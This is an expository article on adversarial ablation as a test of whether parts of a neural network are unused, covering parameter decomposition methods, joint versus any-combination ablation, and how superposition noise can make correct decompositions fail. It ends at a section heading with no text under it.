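# Adversarial ablation as a test of whether parts of a neural network are unused

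## What it means to call part of a network unused

Adversarial ablation is a test used in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained neural networks compute their outputs. Researchers split a network into parts and claim that only a few matter on a given input. To test the claim, they use an optimiser to search the supposedly unused parts for the combination whose removal changes the output most. If removing even that combination barely changes the output, the claim has passed a hard test. If the output changes a lot, either some of the "unused" parts were in use or the optimiser has combined many negligible effects into a large one.

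### Weights, activations and parts that do nothing

A language model takes in text and outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one). It represents the text as lists of numbers, which pass through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the current list by one or more weight matrices, which are tables of numbers set during training, and then applies a simple nonlinear function. A common one is the ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The lists are the network's activations, a single entry after the nonlinearity is a neuron, and one complete run from input to output is a forward pass. The weights, also called parameters, are the same for every input, while the activations vary with the input.

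Nobody can read a matrix with a million entries, so researchers look for smaller pieces to study one at a time. The architecture already divides a network into layers, neurons, and attention heads (the units that move information from one position in the text to another), but these often do several unrelated jobs or share one job among them. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) proposed splitting the parameters themselves. Its example is a network that stores the fact that the sky is blue. The weights behind this fact may be scattered over many neurons and several layers, but deleting exactly those weights should not change the output on an input where the fact plays no role. Proponents of the approach acknowledge that they are assuming real networks contain such separable mechanisms.

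*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that weights can have no effect on a network's output for a given input in at least two ways. The weights may respond only to a certain direction in activation space, and the current activation may be orthogonal to that direction, meaning that it has no component along it. Or the weights may respond, but their output feeds a ReLU neuron that stays at zero anyway.

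Both cases fit into a matrix with two rows and two columns. A component is one of several parts that add up to the network's original parameters. A subcomponent is a component that lies within one weight matrix and has rank one, so that two vectors describe it completely: a read direction $V$ and a write direction $U$. Given an activation $x$, the subcomponent $UV^\top$ takes the dot product of $V$ and $x$, which is a single number, and outputs $U$ multiplied by that number. The decomposition of a matrix is then

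$$W \approx \sum_c U_c V_c^\top,$$

and a small instance of it, with subcomponents A and B, is

$$\begin{pmatrix}2 & 0\\ -1 & 3\end{pmatrix} = \underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}2\\ -1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\end{pmatrix}}_{A} + \underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}0\\ 3\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0 & 1\end{pmatrix}}_{B}.$$

Subcomponent B reads the second entry of the activation and writes three times that amount to the second neuron. With a ReLU after the matrix, three activations give three different results.

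| Activation | B reads | Neurons, full matrix | Neurons without B |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0 | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| (1, −1) | −1 | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| (1, 1) | 1 | (2, 2) | (2, 0) |

The network uses B only on (1, 1). On (1, 0), the read direction of B is orthogonal to the activation. On (1, −1), B writes −3, but A alone pushes the second neuron below zero, so the neuron is off with or without B.

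The same matrix can be split into rank-one pieces in infinitely many other ways, such as by rows instead of columns, and the pieces always sum to the original matrix. Parameter decomposition methods choose a split by training the pieces so that as few as possible are necessary on each input.

Training rarely makes the sum exact. Suppose it arrives at a write direction of (0, 2.9) for B. The difference between $W$ and the sum of the subcomponents is then a matrix with 0.1 in the lower right corner and zeros elsewhere. Bushnaq and colleagues keep this leftover term as one more part of each matrix, so that the parts add up to the original. They treat it as unused on every input because it can have any rank, and a complicated computation could remain there unexplained. In the small example, dropping it on (1, 1) lowers the second neuron from 2 to 1.9. They decomposed 24 matrices in a language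 model with 67 million parameters, and dropping all the leftover terms while keeping every subcomponent raised the prediction loss from 2.71 to 2.72. The increase is small, but the original model had needed the last 18 per cent or so of its training compute to get from 2.72 to 2.71.

### Removing activations and removing weights

Ablation means disabling part of a network and running the network without it. Most interpretability work ablates activations, which creates a problem because the later layers still need a number in place of each one removed.

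Zero ablation replaces a neuron's activation with zero, but there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out. If a neuron's activation stays around 5 on all ordinary text, the later layers have never received a zero from it. Mean ablation uses the neuron's average activation over many inputs, and resample ablation uses its activation on some other input. Both keep the network closer to its usual activations, but they also remove less, because whatever is constant across the inputs stays in place. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) counts this as an advantage for isolating a narrow task. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) favours resampling because every replacement is then a value that the neuron actually takes.

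The choice of replacement value greatly affects the results. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways a replacement can do damage. It deletes information about the input, which is the effect the experimenter wants to measure, but it can also "spoof" the later layers by giving them information that is false or that contradicts the rest. To separate the two effects, they searched for the constant that does the least harm. They tested this on GPT-2 small, an early language model, as it completed sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to". For the median part of the model, the best constant did 33 per cent of the harm done by mean ablation, 18 per cent of that done by resampling and 11 per cent of that done by zero ablation. Most of the importance measured by the usual methods was therefore an effect of the replacement.

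Removing weights avoids the choice of a replacement value, since it uses neither an average nor a second input. Ablating B means subtracting its matrix from $W$, which leaves an ordinary weight matrix that the same architecture can run.

Subtracting B, however, has exactly the same effect as setting B's contribution to the layer's output to zero. Like zero ablation, then, removing a part that the network does use can give later layers activations unlike those they normally receive. This does not matter for a part that is truly unused, because the output should be the same whether the part's contribution is present in full, halved, or absent.

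### Masks and causal importance

Partial removal needs a dial. A mask is a number between 0 (removed) and 1 (kept) by which a component is multiplied in an ablated run, so that the matrix becomes $\sum_c m_c U_c V_c^\top$, plus the leftover term with a mask of its own. How far the dial may turn depends on the component's causal importance $g$, a number from 0 to 1 that sets the lowest value its mask may take on the input in question:

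$$m = g + (1-g)\,r, \qquad 0 \le r \le 1.$$

Whoever runs the test can choose $r$ freely. If $g$ is 1, the mask is 1 whatever $r$ is, and the component stays. If $g$ is 0.4, the mask can be anything from 0.4 to 1. If $g$ is 0, the mask can be anything from 0 to 1, and the component counts as unused on that input.

Measuring causal importance directly would require trying every possible removal on every input. Bushnaq and colleagues instead train a second network to predict causal importance from the language model's activations. This predictor has eight layers, compared with the language model's four, and is more than twice as wide. During training, one penalty pushes all its predictions towards 0, while another penalises any change that the resulting ablations cause in the language model's output. A causal importance of 0 is therefore a prediction that can be wrong.

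The decomposition of the 67-million-parameter model has about 10,000 subcomponents that are ever needed. On average, only 205 of them have a causal importance above 0 at a given token, so the decomposition predicts that the other 9,800 or so are unused there.

Judging whether the output "stayed the same" requires a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. For language models the usual measure is the KL divergence, $\sum_i P_i \ln(P_i/Q_i)$, where $P$ holds the probabilities from the intact model and $Q$ those from the ablated one. The unit is the nat, and 0 means that the two sets are identical. If the intact model assigns 0.9 and 0.1 to the only two possible next words, and ablation shifts these to 0.8 and 0.2, the KL divergence is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.8) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.2), or about 0.04 nats. If ablation shifts them to 0.5 and 0.5, it is 0.37, and at 0.01 and 0.99 it is 3.8. The divergence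 has no upper limit, because the ablated model's probability for the first word can be arbitrarily close to 0.

### More features than dimensions

In the two-by-two example, the subcomponents had orthogonal read directions, so one could easily be idle while the other was active. A matrix with two columns has room for only two orthogonal directions. Networks seem to represent many more features (properties of the input) than orthogonal directions would allow, because they let the directions overlap, which is called superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated it in small networks that had to compress a long list of numbers into a short one and then recover the original.

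Three features in two dimensions are enough to show how superposition works. If the features are equally important and equally rare, the best arrangement is an equilateral triangle, with directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). To recover the features, the network takes the dot product of the activation with each direction and applies a ReLU. When only the first feature is present, the activation is (1, 0) and the dot products are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The two negative values are interference caused by the overlap between directions, and the ReLU sets them to zero, leaving the correct values of 1, 0 and 0. When the first two features occur together, the dot products are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so the network recovers both features at half strength. Superposition is therefore useful when features are rare enough that they seldom occur together.

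The matrix that recovers the features has rank two, so a standard technique such as singular value decomposition would split it into at most two pieces. But the natural split has three subcomponents, one per feature, which is why parameter decomposition allows more subcomponents than a matrix has rows or columns. As a result, an unused subcomponent can still be active. With only the first feature present, the other two subcomponents each have an activation of −0.5, and they count as unused only because the ReLU cancels what they write. In larger networks some of this interference noise reaches the output, and an adversary can exploit it even when the decomposition is sound.

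### From attribution to adversaries

Largely the same researchers developed these ideas through three methods over fifteen months. Attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD; Braun and colleagues, January 2025) used components that were each as large as the whole network. It estimated from gradients how much each component mattered on an input, kept a preset number of the highest-scoring ones and dropped all the others together. This took a great deal of memory, worked only if the preset number was a good guess, and relied on gradient estimates that are often poor. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, June 2025) replaced the large components with rank-one subcomponents and the gradients with a learned causal importance, trained by setting the masks at random within the permitted range. The method (SPD) recovered the known mechanisms of several toy networks.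 In language models, random masks were too weak a test, because an optimiser could find permitted masks that did far more damage. Adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD; Bushnaq and colleagues, April 2026) therefore trains against both random masks and masks that an optimiser has chosen to cause damage.

It is unclear whether VPD works beyond a small model. A forum post announcing the paper, also titled *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, called the approach "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale". Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, then tried it on single matrices from two larger models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-3-8B. They showed a language model four text examples on which the same component was active, plus one from a different component, and asked it to find the intruder. It succeeded 20 and 22 per cent of the time for VPD's components, compared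 with 20 per cent expected from guessing. Their own method, which ties each component to a feature in the activations and omits the ablation training, reached 62 and 57 per cent.

VPD scores poorly here, but the score measures whether the texts on which a component is active resemble one another. A component could get a perfect score and still affect the output on texts where it supposedly does nothing. Testing for this requires removing the component on those texts, and the result may depend on which of the other 9,800 or so unused subcomponents are also removed, and by how much. One could require the output to be preserved when all of them are removed at once, or under every combination of removals. These are very different requirements, so a definition of "unused on this input" has to specify which one it means.

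## Why unused parts should be removable in any combination

If a language model has 9,800 unused subcomponents at some token, removing all of them together is one experiment. Choosing which ones to remove gives 2^9,800 possible experiments, and partial removals add infinitely many more. Braun and colleagues argued that unused subcomponents should pass all of these experiments, and later parameter decomposition methods kept the requirement. The requirement is this strict because a worthless decomposition can perfectly pass the single experiment of removing all the unused subcomponents together.

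### The condition

Let $f(x \mid W)$ be the output of a network with weights $W$ on an input $x$, and let $g_c$ be the causal importance of component $c$ on that input. As before, the component's mask in an ablated run is $m_c = g_c + (1-g_c)\,r_c$. Write $W'(r)$ for the weights that result from a particular choice of all the $r_c$. The any-combination condition is then

$$f(x \mid W'(r)) \approx f(x \mid W) \quad \text{for every } r \in [0,1]^n,$$

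where $n$ counts all the components, including the leftover terms, whose importance is always 0.

Setting every $r_c$ to 1 gives back the intact network. Setting every $r_c$ to 0 removes as much as the importances allow. If the importances are all 0 or 1, this is joint ablation, which keeps the important components whole and removes everything else. The permitted choices form a cube with one axis per unused component. Joint ablation tests only one corner of the cube, while the condition covers all of it. In a language model, Bushnaq and colleagues give each component a separate mask at each token position, so the cube for a 512-token text has 512 times as many axes as the cube for one token.

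In their appendix defining an inactive component, Braun and colleagues begin with the natural first idea, joint ablation, in which they keep a few components, drop the rest and check whether the output stays the same. They then replace this with the stricter definition, because two active and important components could cancel each other out. In their forum post on VPD, Bushnaq and colleagues note that some methods for finding subnetworks still just look for the largest set of parts they can remove without changing the output.

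### Cancellation, backups and inert parts

Two components are enough to show how the tests differ. Suppose the intact network outputs the number 10, and A and B are the only components that might be unused. Their masks are $a$ and $b$. In the first case, A adds 3 to the output and B subtracts 3. In the second, A and B both send a signal to a later neuron, which lowers the output only if their combined signal falls below 1. In the third, A does nothing on this input and B adds 3.

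| Case | Output | Intact | Without A | Without B | Without both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B cancel | 10 + 3a − 3b | 10 | 7 | 13 | 10 |
| A and B are backups | 10 − 3 ReLU(1 − a − b) | 10 | 10 | 10 | 7 |
| A is inert | 7 + 3b | 10 | 10 | 7 | 7 |

A researcher who wants to call as few components important as possible would reach these verdicts:

| Case | Removing one at a time | Joint ablation | Any combination |
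|---|---|---|---|
| A and B cancel | A and B important | neither important | A and B important |
| A and B are backups | neither important | A or B important | A or B important |
| A is inert | B important | B important | B important |

Removing both components of the cancelling pair leaves the output at 10, so joint ablation wrongly suggests that both are unused, although each moves the output by 3. Under the any-combination condition, neither can count as unused. Marking only A as important does not satisfy this condition, since removing B would still raise the output to 13.

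Removing one component at a time reveals that the cancelling pair is used, but it fails on the backups. Removing either backup alone has no effect, so both look unused, yet removing both drops the output to 7. Requiring that parts be removable in any combination catches both mistakes because it covers the single removals and the joint removal.

But it does not determine which backup is important. If A has importance 1, its mask is always 1, and the output stays at 10 whatever happens to B. The same holds if A and B are swapped. Giving both an importance of 0.5 also works, because two masks of at least 0.5 each always add up to at least 1.

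The penalties used in training determine which of these solutions is chosen. Bushnaq and colleagues penalise the sum of $g^p$ over all components, lowering $p$ from 2 to 0.4 during training. At $p = 2$, the penalty is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 for the shared solution and 1 for a single important component, so it favours sharing. At $p = 0.4$, the penalty for sharing is about 1.52 and the penalty for a single component is still 1, so it favours the single component. Another penalty grows faster than linearly with how often a component is important, which favours whichever of A and B the network needs on fewer other inputs. The resulting choice doesn't reflect a difference between what A and B do on the input in question.

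So "B is unused" means only that the network can do without B as long as A stays. Someone who takes it to mean that A is responsible for the network's behaviour, and deletes A to change that behaviour, will see no change.

Partial removal matters too, even for a single component. Suppose component A feeds two neurons with opposite effects on the output, and the second neuron responds only when A is above half strength. If a is the strength of A, the output is 10 + 6 [ReLU(a) − 2 ReLU(a − 0.5)]. The output is 10 when A is fully present or fully removed, but 13 when A is at half strength. The two effects cancel at full strength, so comparing full removal with full retention doesn't reveal them.

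Braun and colleagues tried a modest version of the stricter test on a toy network that computes 100 functions with 50 neurons. They had trained the components with joint ablation alone. They then removed a random half of the components while sparing those responsible for the current input. This usually changed the output only slightly, whereas removing a random half that included the responsible components did far more damage. But even when the responsible components were spared, the errors fell into two clusters, one noticeably worse than the other. Some components had partly taken over the computation of a second function, and removing them increased the error whenever that function was in use.

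### A lookup table that passes joint ablation

A decomposition can easily contain parts that exactly cancel each other, even though a trained network may seem to have little reason to contain them, because the parts only have to add up to the original weights. Adding any matrix to one component and subtracting it from another leaves the sum unchanged.

Bushnaq and colleagues give an extreme example of this freedom. For every training input, they invent a component that produces the network's output on that input by itself, and they assign it importance 1 on that input and 0 on every other. They then add one last component, with importance 0 everywhere, that equals the original weights minus all the invented components, so that the full set adds up exactly to the original weights. On each input, jointly ablating the components with importance 0 leaves only the one invented for that input,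 so the output is correct.

A linear network with two weights is enough to try this out. If the weights are (2, 3), the output is twice the first input entry plus three times the second.

| Input | Network's output | Invented component | Its output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 2 | (2, 7) | 2 |
| (0, 1) | 3 | (−4, 3) | 3 |
| (1, 1) | 5 | (6, −1) | 5 |

The invented components add up to (4, 9), so the last component is (−2, −6). Joint ablation gives a perfect score on all three inputs, with one component in use for each. But the 7 and the −4 are arbitrary, and the decomposition is useless for inputs outside the table. For example, on (1, −1) the network outputs −1, while the three invented components output −5, −7 and 7.

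This decomposition fails when the supposedly unused components must be removable in any combination. On the input (1, 0), those components contribute −4, 6 and −2. They sum to zero, so removing all three leaves the output at 2. But keeping only (6, −1) alongside the component said to be used raises the output to 8, and keeping only the other two lowers it to −4.

No choice of numbers would make the table satisfy the condition. A component that is unused on both (1, 0) and (0, 1) must contribute nothing on either, so both its entries are 0 and it cannot output 5 on (1, 1). The split into (2, 0) and (0, 3) does satisfy the condition. Each of these components is unused on either (1, 0) or (0, 1), and both are important on (1, 1).

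This proof needs more inputs than there are weights. If (1, 0) and (1, 1) were the only inputs, the components (2, −2) and (0, 5) would add up to (2, 3), and each would produce the right output on its own input and exactly 0 on the other. These components would form a lookup table with one entry per input and still pass under every combination. The condition therefore blocks memorisation only when the data are varied enough that the entries interfere with one another. By a crude count, the decomposition of the 67-million-parameter model should easily avoid this problem, since it covers about 28 million parameters and its training used some 13 billion token positions.

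Braun and colleagues had described a coarser version of the same trick a year earlier, with one unrelated expert network for each task instead of one component for each input. The danger is also practical. When Bushnaq and colleagues use the causal importances themselves as the masks, which amounts to joint ablation when every importance is 0 or 1, they use the result only as a diagnostic. They report that including it in the training objective makes almost perfect reconstruction trivial without capturing any more of the original computation.

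### Combining explanations of single inputs

A list of the important components on one input explains one prediction. Interpretability researchers want to explain whole behaviours, such as closing brackets, and the any-combination condition justifies merging these lists to do so.

Let $S_1$ be the set of components that are important on input $x_1$, and $S_2$ the set for $x_2$. Now run the network on $x_1$ with all the components in either set and no others. The components in $S_1$ are present, as they must be. The remaining members of $S_2$ are unused on $x_1$, so the condition allows any mask for them, including 1. Everything outside both sets is also unused, and its mask of 0 is allowed as well. The whole run is therefore one of the permitted combinations, and its output has to match the original. The same reasoning applies to $x_2$, which gives

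$$f(x_1 \mid S_1 \cup S_2) \approx f(x_1 \mid W) \quad\text{and}\quad f(x_2 \mid S_1 \cup S_2) \approx f(x_2 \mid W).$$

The argument works for any number of inputs, and the errors do not add up. If every permitted combination stays within 0.1 nats of the original, so does the union of a thousand sets on each of the thousand inputs, because each run with the union is a permitted combination.

Joint ablation does not guarantee this. In the lookup table, (2, 7) suffices on the input (1, 0) and (−4, 3) suffices on (0, 1), but their sum is (−2, 10), which outputs −2 instead of 2 on the first input and 10 instead of 3 on the second. With the sound decomposition, (2, 0) and (0, 3) add up to (2, 3), which is right on both inputs.

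The guarantee covers only the inputs that went into the union, since a new input may need other components. It also doesn't ensure that the union is small. At 205 important subcomponents per token, about 50 tokens whose important subcomponents don't overlap would include all of the roughly 10,000 subcomponents. A union is informative only if related inputs repeatedly use the same components.

The argument also needs far less than the full condition. It requires the output to be preserved when the extra components are ones that other inputs need, but not under partial masks or for subsets that no input would need. A decomposition could fail in some of those cases and still allow explanations to be combined. Bushnaq and colleagues say it is unclear whether their own decomposition is robust enough for this purpose, mainly because they do not know how much robustness is needed.

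### Whether extra capacity produces extra parts

The lookup table is the limiting case of a familiar problem called feature splitting. Many researchers study networks by training a transcoder, a substitute for one of the network's layers that has a large dictionary of units called latents, only a few of which are active at a time. When the dictionary grows, a broad latent tends to split into several narrower ones, so the number of parts researchers find depends on the dictionary size they chose.

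*Making sense of parameter space decomposition* (2025), an introduction to the SPD method, describes a hypothetical network that stores the time of day as a direction in a plane, like the hand of a 24-hour clock. The network has a mechanism for "three hours later" that turns the hand by 45 degrees. This rotation is the sum of two rank-one matrices. A transcoder would tend to learn a separate latent for each time of day.

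The same cheat could be attempted with a parameter decomposition that has one subcomponent per time of day and marks only the matching one as important. If the hand points to midnight, along (1, 0), the midnight subcomponent writes (0.71, 0.71), which is the correct answer, three o'clock. But the hand also has a component of 0.71 along the three o'clock direction. If the supposedly unused three o'clock subcomponent is present, it reads this component and adds (0, 0.71). The hand is then 58 per cent too long and points to about 4:14. Joint ablation doesn't detect this error because it removes the three o'clock subcomponent.

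Braun and colleagues originally argued that parameter decomposition should avoid splitting because additional components would prevent the total from matching the network's weights. The paper on SPD by Bushnaq and colleagues repeated this argument. The argument is incomplete, since the lookup table matches the weights exactly because of its last component. In the paper on VPD, Bushnaq and colleagues instead give the any-combination condition as the main reason.

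Early evidence came from toy networks. In one with five input features, Bushnaq and colleagues placed a two-by-two identity matrix between the layers. SPD had 20 subcomponents available for the input matrix and used five, one per feature. For the identity matrix it used two, the fewest that can add up to it. In a second toy network, however, a strong penalty on importance broke a matrix of rank 50 into about 100 pieces, roughly one per input feature. The researchers later traced this to a bug that let masks fall slightly below 0, outside the permitted range, and report that the splitting largely disappeared once they fixed it.

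Four runs of the language model's decomposition used half, one, two and four times the original number of available subcomponents, from about 19,000 to about 156,000. A subcomponent counted as live if it was active at least once per million tokens. (The figure of about 10,000 for the main decomposition comes from a different cutoff.) All four runs had between 6,500 and 7,000 live subcomponents, with about the same sparsity and reconstruction quality. By comparison, transcoders with 4,000 and 32,000 latents kept nearly all of them alive.

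Bushnaq and colleagues also measured splitting directly. They compared the write directions of a small decomposition with those of a large one and counted two parts as matching if their cosine similarity was above 0.5. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for orthogonal ones.) In the small transcoder for single layers, 57.0 per cent of latents had more than one match in the large transcoder. In the smallest VPD run, 2.7 per cent of parts had more than one match in the largest run.

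The 2.7 per cent is weaker evidence than it looks. Multiple matches are less likely when the larger run has no more live parts than the smaller one, so the low figure partly follows from the flat count. It may also be low because VPD runs differ so much from one another. When the researchers repeated VPD with different random seeds, the best match for a write direction had an average similarity of only 0.48, compared with 0.81 for the single-layer transcoders. Many subcomponents therefore probably have no match above 0.5, let alone two. The steady count across an eightfold range of capacity is stronger evidence, particularly since the penalty on frequent use favours splitting subcomponents during training.

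Even this does not show that the adversary causes the pattern, because Bushnaq and colleagues saw the same pattern in every model they decomposed with SPD, which removes unused subcomponents only by random amounts. That fits the clock example, where almost any random mask leaves some of the three o'clock subcomponent in place. The experiments support testing more than the joint ablation, but they do not show how much of the benefit comes from adversarial removals rather than random ones.

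### When several pieces make up one mechanism

The clock mechanism also gives a reason to object to the condition. It is a single mechanism of rank two, so VPD has to represent it as two subcomponents, each with its own mask. The adversary can then remove one subcomponent and keep the other, even though the two are meant to work together. Bushnaq and colleagues concede that this is stricter than testing the whole component with a single mask.

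The harm arises on inputs where the mechanism is idle. Take the two-by-two identity matrix again, split like this:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix} = \underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}0.5 & 0.5\\ 0.5 & 0.5\end{pmatrix}}_{P} + \underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}0.5 & -0.5\\ -0.5 & 0.5\end{pmatrix}}_{Q}.$$

Suppose the activation is (0, 1) and the later layers do not use the second neuron on this input. The full matrix writes (0, 1), so the first neuron receives 0 whether the matrix is present, halved or absent, and the matrix as a whole is unused. But P writes (0.5, 0.5) and Q writes (−0.5, 0.5). Removing only P changes the first neuron to −0.5, and removing only Q changes it to 0.5. Both have to count as important because their effects on the first neuron cancel only when both are present in equal amounts, even though removing them together changes nothing that the later layers use.

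The problem in this example could be blamed on the split, since dividing the identity matrix by columns gives pieces that write (0, 0) and (0, 1), and both are removable here. The strict test would push training towards this better split, which is a point in its favour. But changing the split isn't enough if the network uses the plane in many orientations, as it would with a clock. Suppose the activation points in three different directions on three inputs, and on each input the later layers ignore exactly that direction. The identity matrix is unused on all three inputs, but no single split into two pieces leaves both pieces removable on all three.

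Testing the pieces of a mechanism separately cannot make a used mechanism look unused. If two pieces can be removed in every combination, then so can their sum, because removing the sum means giving both pieces the same mask. Separate testing can, however, make an unused mechanism look important. The resulting list of important parts is therefore longer than the network needs, and Bushnaq and colleagues do not know how much longer.

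APD did not have this difficulty because its components could have any rank. VPD groups its subcomponents only after training, according to which ones tend to be important together. The researchers suggest that a future method could group them during training and use the groups to inform the choice of masks. With the existing method, one could still give all the subcomponents in a group the same mask and repeat the search for damaging combinations. If the damage fell sharply, much of the apparent fragility would have come from removing only parts of mechanisms. The present groups are probably too crude for a conclusive test, because the grouping compares importances only at the same token position and so can miss an attention mechanism whose parts act at different positions.

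## How interference noise can make a correct decomposition fail

A correct decomposition can still fail the any-combination test. Suppose researchers knew all the circuits in a network, where a circuit is a set of weights that together carry out one computation, and split the parameters into those circuits. On a typical input the network would use only a few circuits, and removing all the others at once would hardly change the output. But if the circuits are in superposition, each idle circuit can add a tiny error to the output. These errors mostly cancel out, but an adversary can prevent the cancellation by removing only some of the idle circuits.

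### Ten thousand small errors

Suppose the circuits in use contribute 1 to an output, and 10,000 idle circuits each contribute either 0.001 or −0.001, with signs as random as coin tosses. The sum of 10,000 random signs is typically about 100, the square root of 10,000, because most of the pluses cancel most of the minuses. Together the idle circuits therefore shift the output by only about 0.1. How far the output moves when they are gone depends on which ones go:

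| Removed | Typical change in the output |
|---|---|
| One idle circuit | 0.001 |
| Every idle circuit, each by a random amount | 0.06 |
| A random half of the idle circuits | 0.07 |
| All the idle circuits | 0.1 |
| Only the idle circuits that contribute −0.001 | 5 |

The last removal takes away about 5,000 negative contributions and leaves about 5,000 positive ones, so the output rises from about 1 to about 6. With $N$ idle circuits that each contribute $\pm\varepsilon$, the typical changes are

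$$\text{random half: } \varepsilon\sqrt{N/2}, \qquad \text{only the negative ones: } \varepsilon N/2.$$

The adversary's advantage over random removal is the ratio of the two, $\sqrt{N/2}$. It is about 71 in this example and grows with the number of circuits.

The gap between random and adversarial ablation is wider when measured in KL divergence. Suppose the output is the log-odds of one next word against another (the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities), so that an output of 1 gives the first word a probability of 0.73. Removing a random half of the idle circuits then produces a KL divergence of about 0.0005 nats. An adversary maximizing the divergence would remove the positive contributions instead of the negative ones. That lowers the output to −4 and the first word's probability to 0.02, producing a divergence of 2.4 nats, nearly 5,000 times as much. For small shifts,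 KL divergence grows with the square of the shift, which is why a shift 71 times as large produces a divergence several thousand times as large.

Random ablations would practically never reveal the problem. If exactly half of the contributions are positive, and each circuit is removed independently with probability 1/2, the chance of moving the output by even 0.5 is less than one in $10^{22}$. Such a case would almost certainly not occur even in the roughly 13 billion token positions of VPD's training run.

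A decomposition of this network can pass the test only if almost every circuit is marked as important. If researchers tolerate a change of 0.1, no more than 200 of the 10,000 idle circuits can count as unused, because about 100 of those 200 would be negative and removing just those would change the output by about 0.1. Giving every idle circuit a causal importance of 0.98 would also pass, but both decompositions would be useless as explanations. Ablating all 10,000 idle circuits together changes the output by only about 0.1, so they could all count as unused under a joint ablation test.

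Bushnaq and colleagues describe this kind of attack in their paper on VPD. They want to treat the idle circuits as unimportant, so they restrict the adversary instead of requiring complete robustness, though they concede that these circuits are still slightly involved in the computation.

Larger networks are more exposed to this failure, even if their ordinary noise is no larger. Suppose each idle circuit's contribution shrinks as the number of idle circuits grows, so that their total typical error stays at 0.1. Removing only the negative contributions then shifts the output by 0.5 with 100 idle circuits, by 1 with 400, and by 50 with a million.

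### Where the noise comes from

Storing many features in a few dimensions is much easier than computing with them. In theory, the number of features a layer can store grows exponentially with its width, but the number of independent circuits a network can run over several layers grows only with the square of the width.

*Circuits in Superposition* (Bushnaq and Mendel, 2024) describes a way to pack $T$ small networks into a large one. Each small network, or circuit, has $d$ neurons per layer, and the large network has $D$, fewer than the $Td$ it would need to give every circuit its own neurons. This can work if no more than $z$ of the circuits receive a nonzero input at the same time. Bushnaq and Mendel concluded that the number of circuits that fit depends on the number of weights in the large network, not on its number of neurons. That conclusion has held up, but their error calculation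 was right only for one layer. With their way of embedding the circuits, the noise grows too much from layer to layer, and they added a correction notice in August 2025.

The corrected construction, from June 2025, assigns each neuron of a small circuit to $S$ neurons of the large network. To find out what the small neuron's value is, the network averages over those $S$ copies. A numbering scheme based on prime factors ensures that the copies belonging to two different circuits never overlap in more than one place. The weight matrix of a layer is

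$$W = \sum_{t=1}^{T} E_t\, w_t\, U_t.$$

Here $U_t$ averages the copies to recover the $d$ values of circuit $t$, $w_t$ is the circuit's small weight matrix, and $E_t$ copies the results to the neurons assigned to the circuit in the next layer. The weights are therefore the sum of one term per circuit, so the correct decomposition is known in advance.

When circuit A is active and circuit B is idle, noise can pass from A to B and back to A. In the first layer, A sets its neurons to the right values, but one of them may also belong to B. When the network averages over B's copies, it should then get 0, but it gets $1/S$ of A's value. In the second layer, B's weights process this false reading like a real input, and the result goes to B's neurons in that layer. If one of those also belongs to A, A's value is slightly wrong from there on.

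This second error is the serious one because of the number of circuits that contribute to it. Only the few active circuits have activations that can leak into others, but all $T$ circuits have weights, and those weights remain in place when the circuits are idle. Up to a constant factor, the typical error in an active circuit at layer $l$ is

$$\frac{d}{D}\sqrt{(l-1)\,z\,T} \qquad \text{for } l \ge 2.$$

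Doubling the number of circuits raises the error by 41 per cent, and doubling the width of the network halves it. The formula also implies that the larger error never occurs in toy networks with a single computing layer, so a decomposition method can do well on them without being tested against that error.

With 557 circuits of width 4 in a network of width 1,000, one active circuit and six copies of each neuron, the formula gives an error of about 0.09 in the second layer. Counting overlaps gives a similar figure. About 80 idle circuits share a neuron with the active one in the first layer, and about 12 of these share one with it again in the second. Each of the 12 sends back about 1/36 of the original signal, or 0.028, and with random signs these contributions typically add up to a little under 0.1. An adversary that removed only the negative ones would shift the result by about 0.17, two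 and a half times the effect of removing a random half. By this rough count, an adversary has few contributions to choose from in any one layer of a network this small. The large advantage in the earlier example depends on thousands of contributions reaching the same output.

Unchecked errors would grow at each layer by a factor of about $\sqrt{Td/D}$, which exceeds 1 whenever the circuits have more neurons in total ($Td$) than the network has ($D$). In the network with 557 circuits, the factor is 1.5, so five layers would multiply an error by more than seven. The corrected construction avoids this by requiring each circuit to output exactly zero when its input is at most slight noise. The ReLU cuts off small disturbances, so neurons that serve only idle circuits stay at zero and noise can travel only through the few neurons that active circuits use. The squared error then grows in proportion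 to depth instead of exponentially.

Other designs also suppress noise during the computation. According to the summary in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026), one alternates computing layers with error-correction layers, and another applies a threshold after every stage.

These designs guard against the noise that ordinary inputs produce. *The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) calculates how wide a stored vector must be for a single layer to read off whether both features in any given pair are present, out of $m$ yes-or-no features. If $k$ features are present and $m$ is vastly larger than $k$, the necessary width is between 2 and 16 times $k \log m$, depending on how the designer sets the thresholds and whether rare failures are acceptable. The calculation assumes random feature directions and random inputs. It also shows that one unlucky draw can make many outputs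 wrong at once, because many outputs depend on the same features.

The corrected construction also has a worst-case error bound that holds for every permitted set of active circuits. This bound is only about $\sqrt{z\log T}$ times the typical error, or 2.5 times for one active circuit out of 557. But it assumes that every circuit's weights stay in place. An adversary who can only choose the worst input is much weaker than one who can choose which noise contributions to remove, because the second adversary's advantage grows with the square root of the number of contributions.

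### Rotating vectors in superposition

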